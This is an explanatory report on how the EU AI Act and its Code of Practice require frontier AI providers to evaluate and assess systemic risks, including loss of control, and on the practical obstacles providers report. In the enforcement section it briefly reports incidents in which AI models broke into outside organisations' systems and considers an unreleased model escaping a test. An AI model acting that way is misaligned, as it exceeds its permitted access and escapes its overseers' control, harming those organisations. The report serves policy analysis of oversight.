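# Practical obstacles to risk assessment and model evaluation by general-purpose AI providers

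## What the law asks of providers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the French company Mistral's models as examples. The European Union regulates such models through the AI Act, a 2024 law. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, and are heaviest for the most capable models. Providers of the most capable models must test them, judge how dangerous they are, reduce the danger and justify the release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Each of these steps is hard in practice. Test methods are immature, standards are unsettled, independent testers are few, and models change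 after they are assessed.

### When a model falls under the rules

The legal definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page reproduces, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.

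The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, poses systemic risk. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at full speed, would take about twelve days to reach that total. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and products that depend on the model.

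A provider whose model will meet the criteria must notify the AI Office without delay, EUbusiness reports. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk.

A compute threshold is attractive because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, but the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would carry the extra duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months.

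The threshold may also miss important models. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". The student can gain many of the teacher's abilities, yet the Commission's guidelines do not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, but someone has to identify it first. The Commission lists the threshold as under review.

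### Evaluation and assessment in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act puts four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

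The first two duties are distinct, though model evaluation is one input to risk assessment. A model evaluation is any test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes. Risk assessment is the whole process of identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable, so a provider can run an evaluation perfectly and still get the assessment wrong. For example, an evaluation might find that a model correctly answers 80% of a set of expert questions on handling viruses. Whether the model raises the risk of a deadly outbreak also depends on who would use it, what else they would need, what the safeguards would block and how bad the outcome could be.

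Article 55 sets out these duties but not how to carry them out. The safety and security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how, and its full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The Code is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. Providers that have not signed must show the Commission other adequate means of meeting Article 55.

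### One model from training to release

Take an imaginary company that is training a model called Heron and expects to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and plans to release Heron on 1 June. If the company has signed the Code, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | What must exist |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The notification to the Commission |
| 1 March | A Safety and Security Framework with internal approval: four weeks after notification, and in any case two weeks before release |
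| 8 March | An unredacted copy of the Framework at the AI Office, at most five business days after approval |
| During training | Results of lighter tests at trigger points that the company has fixed in advance |
| Before 1 June | A complete risk assessment, with the finding that the risks are acceptable |
| 1 June | A Model Report at the AI Office. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, an interim report is enough, and the full one can follow up to 15 business days later |
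| 1 December | An updated Model Report, if Heron is still among the company's most capable models and has changed since June |
| 1 June 2028 | A review of whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |

The Framework is the company's standing rulebook for all its models. It contains the triggers for the lighter tests (such as a certain amount of compute or a new group of users), the criteria for accepting a risk, the names of those responsible, and a forecast of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has so far. The lighter tests can be automatic. If one gives a worrying result, the company must investigate further and may have to start the full assessment early.

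The full assessment begins with identifying risks. Every signatory must assess four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials significantly easier to bring about, or significantly worse;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure;
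- harmful manipulation: the model serves to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The company cannot drop any of these risks, even if Heron seems harmless. It must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, privacy and the concentration of power. How far to go down such a list is largely up to the company.

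For each risk, the company then writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. One scenario for Heron could describe a person with some biology training but no laboratory experience who uses the model to obtain and grow a dangerous pathogen. Later tests must bring out as much of Heron's ability as that person could. Testers call this elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training.

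Next the company gathers information that does not depend on Heron. It might read the scientific literature, search incident databases, interview experts and check what rival models can already do. In the pathogen scenario it would want to know where past attempts failed, since a model that helps only with an easy step adds little risk.

Model evaluation comes next in the Code's text, though in practice the steps overlap and repeat. The company might give Heron question sets and practical tasks, hire people to attack its safeguards, and run a human uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The tests must cover both what Heron can do and what it tends to do, and some must be open-ended to catch behaviour that nobody predicted. For most risks and methods, the Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum time to give the testing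 team. With some exceptions, qualified outside evaluators must also test the model.

Once it has the results, the company does its risk modelling by setting out each step from the model to the harm. It then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros, but the Code also accepts a verbal score such as "moderate". A signatory can therefore complete this step without giving a number, which helps when the data are poor but makes it harder to compare two companies' estimates.

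After estimating the risks, the company decides whether each one, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It compares Heron with the risk tiers defined in its Framework, adding a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later changes. The tiers are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, and for each risk at least one tier must be higher than any Heron has reached. The company sets the tiers itself but must justify them to the AI Office. If a risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. To reduce the risk, it can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train Heron to refuse certain requests, monitor what users type, open access gradually to vetted customers, or strengthen the protection against theft. It then repeats the whole assessment with the new measures in place.

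The company reports all this to the regulator in the Model Report. The report must contain the argument for why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. The company also hands over every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can read what Heron wrote. The report is due by the time of release, but the Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so Heron can go on sale the same day.

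After release, the company must keep monitoring how people use Heron and report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report runs from the day the company learns of Heron's involvement. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

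### Dates, and what the Digital Omnibus left alone

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could talk to providers from that date but could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules are a separate part of the Act that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of certain regulated products. Wilson Sonsini confirm that the duties and enforcement dates for general-purpose models did not change. The European Commission's consolidated text, as at 27 July 2026, labels passages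 that the Omnibus changed. Its *Article 91* page, on the Commission's power to request information, has no such label.

### Powers, fines and the first requests

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If these fail, the Office can demand documents, information and access to a model in order to evaluate it. It can also require measures to reduce a risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

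Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is therefore €1.5 billion, and €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider can also be fined without having released anything dangerous. Wilson Sonsini warn that it may be fined for ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing the AI Office access to a model for an evaluation. Without that rule, a provider would do better to hide a bad assessment than to hand it over.

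The Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits the account of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, that the requests had gone out that week. Accounts that give 29 August probably rest on a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen from the following weekend, quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

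Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv links that figure to questions about copyright and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety. Virkkunen said the Office was already in close dialogue with certain providers and did not need to write to all of them. The Commission has not published the companies' names.

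Virkkunen said the safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Mätzler, the letters are titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it does not answer that one either.

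In October Virkkunen described the requests again in much the same terms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, and linked the requests to incidents that summer, when the two companies' models broke into outside organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of the Euronews article, the Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. These requests may well be the August letters rather than a second round.

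Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, but the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, its provider could cite the definition to argue that the Act does not apply, while the AI Office could cite Article 55 to argue that it does.

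## What providers say is hard

Nobody appears to have systematically surveyed providers about which of these duties they find difficult. The evidence consists of companies' statements when they signed or refused the Code, the safety policies they have published since, and their remarks to journalists. The signing statements are short and political. The safety policies are more useful because they describe work the companies have tried to do.

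### Who signed, who refused and why

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A company's signature on the Code is weak evidence that it finds the safety duties manageable, because those duties apply only to the few providers with the most advanced models. The German company Aleph Alpha wrote that it signed partly because the Code helps to create legal certainty. A smaller provider can sign for that reason without having to carry out a systemic risk assessment.

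Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July 2025. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, who said that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Kaplan also agreed with other businesses that the rules would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe. In the quoted remarks, he did not specify any of the uncertainties or the measures he objected to, so his complaint is hard to check. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported a year later that Meta had still not signed.

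Meta still has to comply with Article 55, and Kroet notes that companies outside the Code can expect more inspections. It also gave up the only route the Commission has confirmed as adequate. Its refusal is odd given its complaint about uncertainty, and makes more sense if it objected mainly to the measures themselves.

xAI drew the line elsewhere. In the statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. Whatever xAI found intolerable in the Code, it was not the duty to evaluate models and assess their risks.

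Google signed the whole Code, with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final text was better than the early drafts but raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two bear on risk assessment. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted Framework and detailed evaluation results, which could reveal trade secrets. It is less clear what would slow approvals. Providers don't have to wait for the AI Office's permission, so any delay would come from their own testing and internal sign-off.

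Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was friendlier. He told Reuters, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Microsoft would probably sign once it had read the documents, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.

Mistral was among several European AI companies that asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the Code of Practice anyway. The request had some basis, because providers had little time to prepare. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Code was due in May 2025. It came out on 10 July, and the Commission published its accompanying guidelines on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began to apply. However, the Commission could not fine anyone for another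 year.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report from doing the work

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, which announced that it intended to sign the code, OpenAI did not complain about any particular safety duty. It asked the EU to keep compliance simple for European start-ups and smaller businesses, few of which train models near the systemic-risk threshold. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office gained its power to fine, OpenAI again asked for pragmatic, proportionate and flexible rules.

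OpenAI (2026) reports difficulties with harmful manipulation and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May as the public summary of the rulebook that the Code requires. The framework tabulates three risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It has no such table for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more. The framework also describes the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except those for a model's ability to improve AI systems, including itself.

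OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks are better handled by monitoring use after release than by testing before it. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on accounts, money and an audience, which a test of the model alone leaves out. But the Code requires signatories to assess this risk before release, and monitoring begins only once the model is in use. Monitoring also helps little with models that users download and run on their own computers.

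OpenAI reports that governments keep much of the knowledge relevant to nuclear weapons secret, so a company working outside a classified setting cannot fully study whether its model would help someone build one. OpenAI says it will keep working on the question with national security bodies.

OpenAI also says that a high score on any of its capability tests does not prove that a model has reached a dangerous level, though some tests can help to rule this out. Elsewhere in the document, the company treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. But if a result is only a lower bound, a low score does not rule out much either. OpenAI responds by adding safety margins, and it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold only because it could not show that they had not.

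Anthropic was more open from the start about how immature the methods were. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the industry was "still developing best practices" for assessing the systemic risks the Code covers, and that different risks needed different methods. Anthropic (2026) gave the fullest account of the difficulties from any provider in February 2026, when it explained why it was rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rulebook it had followed since September 2023.

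Anthropic's old policy used "if-then" commitments: if a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to apply stricter safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. The third level, ASL-3, was meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on these safeguards, including software that screens users' prompts and the model's answers for dangerous content. It reports that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost.

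Determining whether a model had crossed a threshold proved harder than taking the measures the threshold required. Models clearly approached the thresholds, but Anthropic often could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, a study in which people carry out real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

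Anthropic doubted that it could put the safeguards for the higher levels in place. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting models from theft. RAND judged that meeting the strictest standard, designed to withstand the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic responded by splitting its policy into what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has a separate chapter for the industry recommendations. Article 55 makes no such distinction, so a provider must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its own model whether or not its rivals do the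 same.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry had to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted third-party evaluators and an exemption from competition law that would let rival companies coordinate on safety. Constantin objects that Europe had already put much of this into law in August 2025. The objection is fair on outside evaluation, which the Code already provides for, but weaker on the exemption, because nothing in Article 55 allows competitors to agree on a common pace.

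### Four kinds of difficulty

The difficulties providers report fall into four groups, depending on what would solve them. Some tasks are hard because nobody yet knows how to do them, and only research will change that. Others are feasible but take a lot of money, staff or time. Sometimes a provider could do the work but cannot tell what the regulator wants, and needs guidance. Other tasks depend on cooperation from a government, a competitor or an outside expert.

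| Complaint | Raised by | Kind of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No mature way to assess manipulation before release | OpenAI | Nobody yet knows how |
| Tests cannot settle whether a model has passed a danger threshold | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nobody yet knows how |
| Laboratory studies finish after stronger models are out | Anthropic | High cost, in time |
| Procedures slow down releases | Google | High cost, in time |
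| Compliance may be too complicated for small companies | OpenAI | High cost |
| The Code creates legal uncertainties | Meta | Unclear demands |
| Nuclear risk needs secret information | OpenAI | Someone else's cooperation |
| One company cannot protect a model against the strongest states | Anthropic | Someone else's cooperation |
| Reporting exposes trade secrets | Google | None: an objection to the duty |
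| Measures go beyond the Act | Meta | None: an objection to the duty |

Providers complain most often about speed and flexibility. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all asked the EU to apply the rules in a proportionate or adaptable way. Immature methods come up less often in the signing statements but take up much more of the technical documents. Objections to a duty itself, such as Meta's claim that some measures exceed the Act, are a separate matter. Meta may be right, and a court could one day agree, but that would not make the measures any harder to carry out.

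A scientific difficulty can also become a financial one. When OpenAI or Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, either company can assume that it has and pay for the stricter safeguards, which were affordable at ASL-3. At higher levels of capability, this option is unavailable if the safeguards do not exist or need a government's help. A provider in that position can neither show that the model is safe enough nor protect it as if it were dangerous, so the Code does not allow it to proceed.

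### How much weight the complaints deserve

Providers gain from lighter rules, but they also know more about this work than anyone else, so the AI Office cannot simply ignore them. Researchers cited in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* argue that relying on the companies' technical expertise could give them more influence over how the EU applies its rules.

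One sensible test of a company's statement is whether making it hurts the company. Kaplan's warning about throttled innovation did Meta no harm. Anthropic's admission that it can no longer argue strongly for low biological risk weakens its position, because it has to justify its releases to a regulator that can read the admission. The admission was partly self-interested, since Anthropic used it to explain why it was loosening its own commitments. But OpenAI, a direct competitor, describes much the same gap between passing a test and posing a danger. The best-supported complaint is that evaluation methods are immature.

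Claims that the duties are too heavy look weaker beside what companies had already said they were doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025), an Oxford study, compares the Code's third draft with the safety policies and model documentation of more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The Code has changed since that draft, and the companies have rewritten their policies. A passage in a policy also shows only that a company described a practice, which may be much thinner than what the Code requires. Even so, it is hard to call a measure unworkable when five competitors have published something similar.

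OpenAI made the same point about itself in its signing statement. It listed its 2023 safety framework, the reports it issues with major models, a public page of safety results and a network of outside testers, and wrote that signing reinforced many of these practices. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) agrees that the Code builds on voluntary policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and identifies its templates, deadlines and penalties as the new elements. (Prović works at the AI Office, so the caution about interests applies here too.) The main change for the leading companies is therefore that they must do these things on a schedule, in a prescribed form, and with a regulator reading the results.

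That regulator has reportedly found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, so a company's published policy is a poor guide to whether it could satisfy a formal assessment.

Evidence from people with no stake in lighter rules supports the complaint that the demands are unclear. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) wrote a template to help companies draft their Frameworks and had to give its own interpretation of what one requirement covered. The template also quotes the Code, which requires Frameworks to be "state-of-the-art" and defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A company that copies its best competitors may therefore still fall short, and the standard changes as the field advances.

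In October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The Code divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The analysis identifies the measure on dividing up these roles as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist. If the division of roles inside a company needed this much explanation, providers had reason to be unsure about harder matters.

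Some of the vagueness, though, comes from the flexibility that providers asked for. Prović says that specific rules quickly become obsolete, while general ones leave companies unsure what is required. Providers and regulators are trying to reduce this uncertainty through discussion. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and the European Commission says that it has used its dialogues with providers since 2025 to clarify questions and improve their practices.

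Critics outside industry worry that the conversation will go on too long. Soares reports that before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leadership urging it to use its new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which would address much of the concern about small companies. Touzet also warned against neglecting biological and loss-of-control risks just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November civil-society groups were still pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement.

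A further reply is that providers bring some of the burden on themselves. Anthropic's wet-lab trial was too slow only relative to the pace at which the industry, including Anthropic, releases new models. No law obliges a company to release a stronger model before it has understood the previous one. The same applies to Google's worry about delay, since the provider chooses the release date and can start testing earlier. The companies' best answer is that a provider that waits alone loses customers to those that do not, while the risk from the other models remains. Competition explains why a provider might want a common pace, but it does not make the assessment impossible, since providers could allow more time for it.

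## Unsettled standards and differing laws

Much of the uncertainty about what the EU demands comes from the phrase "state of the art". Article 55 requires protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and the Code calls for state-of-the-art Frameworks, elicitation and tests of safeguards. A provider cannot judge how much testing is enough without knowing what the phrase covers.

### What "state of the art" means

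The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* ranks methods for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best methods at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and goes beyond best practice. The glossary also allows for "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art, which is confusing because the state of the art is already defined as the forefront.

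If most providers test for biological risk with question sets and a few practical tasks, and regard this as the best approach available, it is best practice. Suppose a university group then finds that a short round of extra training before the test brings out far more of a model's ability, and two other laboratories reproduce the result. The new method has a good claim to be state of the art, even if no provider uses it yet. A cleverer method posted online last week that nobody has reproduced belongs to the scientific frontier and probably isn't state of the art.

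A harmonised standard is a technical text that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It gains legal force once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It might describe the newest methods or lag years behind them.

Signatories can use a method less advanced than the state of the art if it conclusively rules out the risk, so a provider with a weak model can save some work. But a provider with a strong model has to know what the state of the art is, and Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine this. Nor does either text explain how to settle competing claims or when to raise expectations in light of new evidence.

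Eder and colleagues propose that the wider community of experts should decide, through peer review, independent reproduction of results and similar checks. If the providers' own acceptance were enough, they argue, the state of the art would be no different from best practice. A method would have to meet three criteria:

- availability: providers can actually adopt it;
- proportionality: it strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more burden justified where the risk is high or uncertain;
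- verifiability: people other than the provider can check the claims made for it.

The extra-training method from the example easily meets the first and third criteria, but its proportionality is harder to judge. If the method costs ten times as much as the question sets and reveals slightly more ability, somebody has to decide whether the gain is worth the money, and there is no agreed unit for measuring either. The proposal would also give more influence to researchers and civil-society groups, where many of its 17 authors work. Still, it is the most specific answer offered so far, and with it a provider would at least know what kind of evidence to collect.

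### Which standards exist

Article 55 requires "standardised protocols" that also reflect the state of the art. It is hard to meet both conditions at once, because a protocol usually becomes standard through years of use, and by then researchers have often found something better.

Some shared tools exist. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a software framework for evaluating language models. Such a tool can make tests easier to repeat and compare, but the tester still has to choose the tasks and decide what score is dangerous. The research organisation FAR.AI published version 1.0 of a minimal standard for safeguards in 2026. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) draws on both and is aimed at the Code. Its evaluation pipeline tests models on baseline prompts, on altered versions of them and in scenarios where the model acts as an agent,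 and reports an average and a worst-case score. Two AI models grade the answers, and the researchers compared their grades with those of two human raters on 96 items. That is a small check for scores that a company might use to justify a release, and publication by one group is not enough to make a protocol a standard.

The better-known international standards deal with organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes the policies, responsibilities and cycle of planning and review that a company should set up to manage AI. The US standards institute NIST has published a profile for generative AI with 12 categories of risk, from information about weapons to intellectual property. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) objects that such frameworks govern whether risk management happens, not what testing reveals about a system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and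 definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management that the AI Act requires. A company could therefore hold an ISO certificate without knowing whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen.

Harmonised standards would settle the matter in law. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them for the AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. They accepted the Commission's request in May 2023. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 ongoing activities and 15 published standards in the committee's programme, some of them international standards that Europe had adopted. The work ran late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts.

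On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard in the Official Journal. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, this standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for high-risk AI systems. It does not help providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's FAQ lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, all of which concern the high-risk rules.

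Almost three and a half years passed between the accepted request and the first citation. At that pace, if the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models today, it would arrive in 2030. The drafters could save time by starting from the Code, but they would face demands for a more open process. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more transparency in how the standards bodies work. Even a finished standard might not name particular tests. *Lost in Vagueness* cites advice from the Commission's research centre that standards should consist of a few general requirements that apply across systems and sectors.

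Without a standard, a provider must choose and defend its own methods. The Code requires tests to be accurate, relevant to the real world and repeatable, and suggests ways to show this, such as peer review, reproduction by outsiders or giving the test code and data to the AI Office. The provider must also record why it chose a particular method and produce that record if the Office asks. For Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, this might be a short file for each risk listing the methods the team considered, the ones it used, the evidence supporting them, and its reasons for rejecting the others. Signatories may also rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions.

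### What following the Code proves

Secondary sources disagree about how much legal protection the Code offers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) claim that a company that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to prove that the company had broken the law. *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that following the Code creates no such presumption.

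Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only compliance with a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, as the Act's *Article 40* confirms for general-purpose models. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) also states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

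Older commentary may also mention a stronger form of approval, which the Omnibus deleted. Article 56 of the EU AI Act used to let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, and give the code "general validity" across the Union. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

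The change left some inconsistencies in the text. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone. Recital 41 states that providers can rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, presumably instead of Article 55(2). The intention is clear enough, but companies' lawyers have to infer it.

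A signatory can use the Code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still find that the company applied it badly. Suppose Heron's testers used weak prompts and an outside group later shows that the model is far more capable than they found. Under the Code, the company has to persuade the Office that its testing was good enough, whereas the Office would have to disprove conformity if the testers had followed a harmonised standard.

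Signing the Code still has practical benefits. The Commission has promised signatories more trust (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Its guidelines suggest that companies outside the Code do a gap analysis comparing their own measures with an adequate code (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore end up comparing its measures with the Code anyway.

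### Can a provider know that it complies?

When Meta complained of legal uncertainty, it did not spell out the reasoning. A strong version would have three premises:

1. The duty refers to a standard that keeps moving.
2. Nobody certifies that a company has met it.
3. The Commission can fine a company that falls short.

It would follow that a provider cannot know in advance whether it complies.

The first premise is true of the most important duties, but much of the Code is fixed. The four compulsory risks, the reporting deadlines, the five samples from each relevant evaluation and the documents due at release do not change as the science advances. A company that refuses the Code still faces the changing standard, because Article 55 itself contains the phrase "state of the art".

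Providers have few ways to get official confirmation that they comply with the law. The AI Office receives the Model Report but does not have to approve it, and the Commission's assessment of the Code covers the text, not any company's conduct. The closest equivalent to a certificate is available only after the Office raises a serious concern. If the company then offers commitments to address it, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. A harmonised standard would help more because following it would create a presumption of conformity, though the authorities could still rebut it.

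The fines in the third premise are large, but under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can impose one only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also take commitments made under a code into account when it sets the amount. Negligence would be hard to show if a company used a published method, recorded its reasons and answered the AI Office's questions. Christoph also looks at the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office might be quicker to fine, though it has fewer people to build a case.

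The argument from unsettled standards shows only that a provider can't be certain it complies. A surgeon must meet a standard of care that changes with medical knowledge, and nobody certifies each operation in advance. Since 2018, EU data protection law has required companies to take account of the state of the art when they secure personal data. Companies handle such rules by keeping good records and accepting some legal risk.

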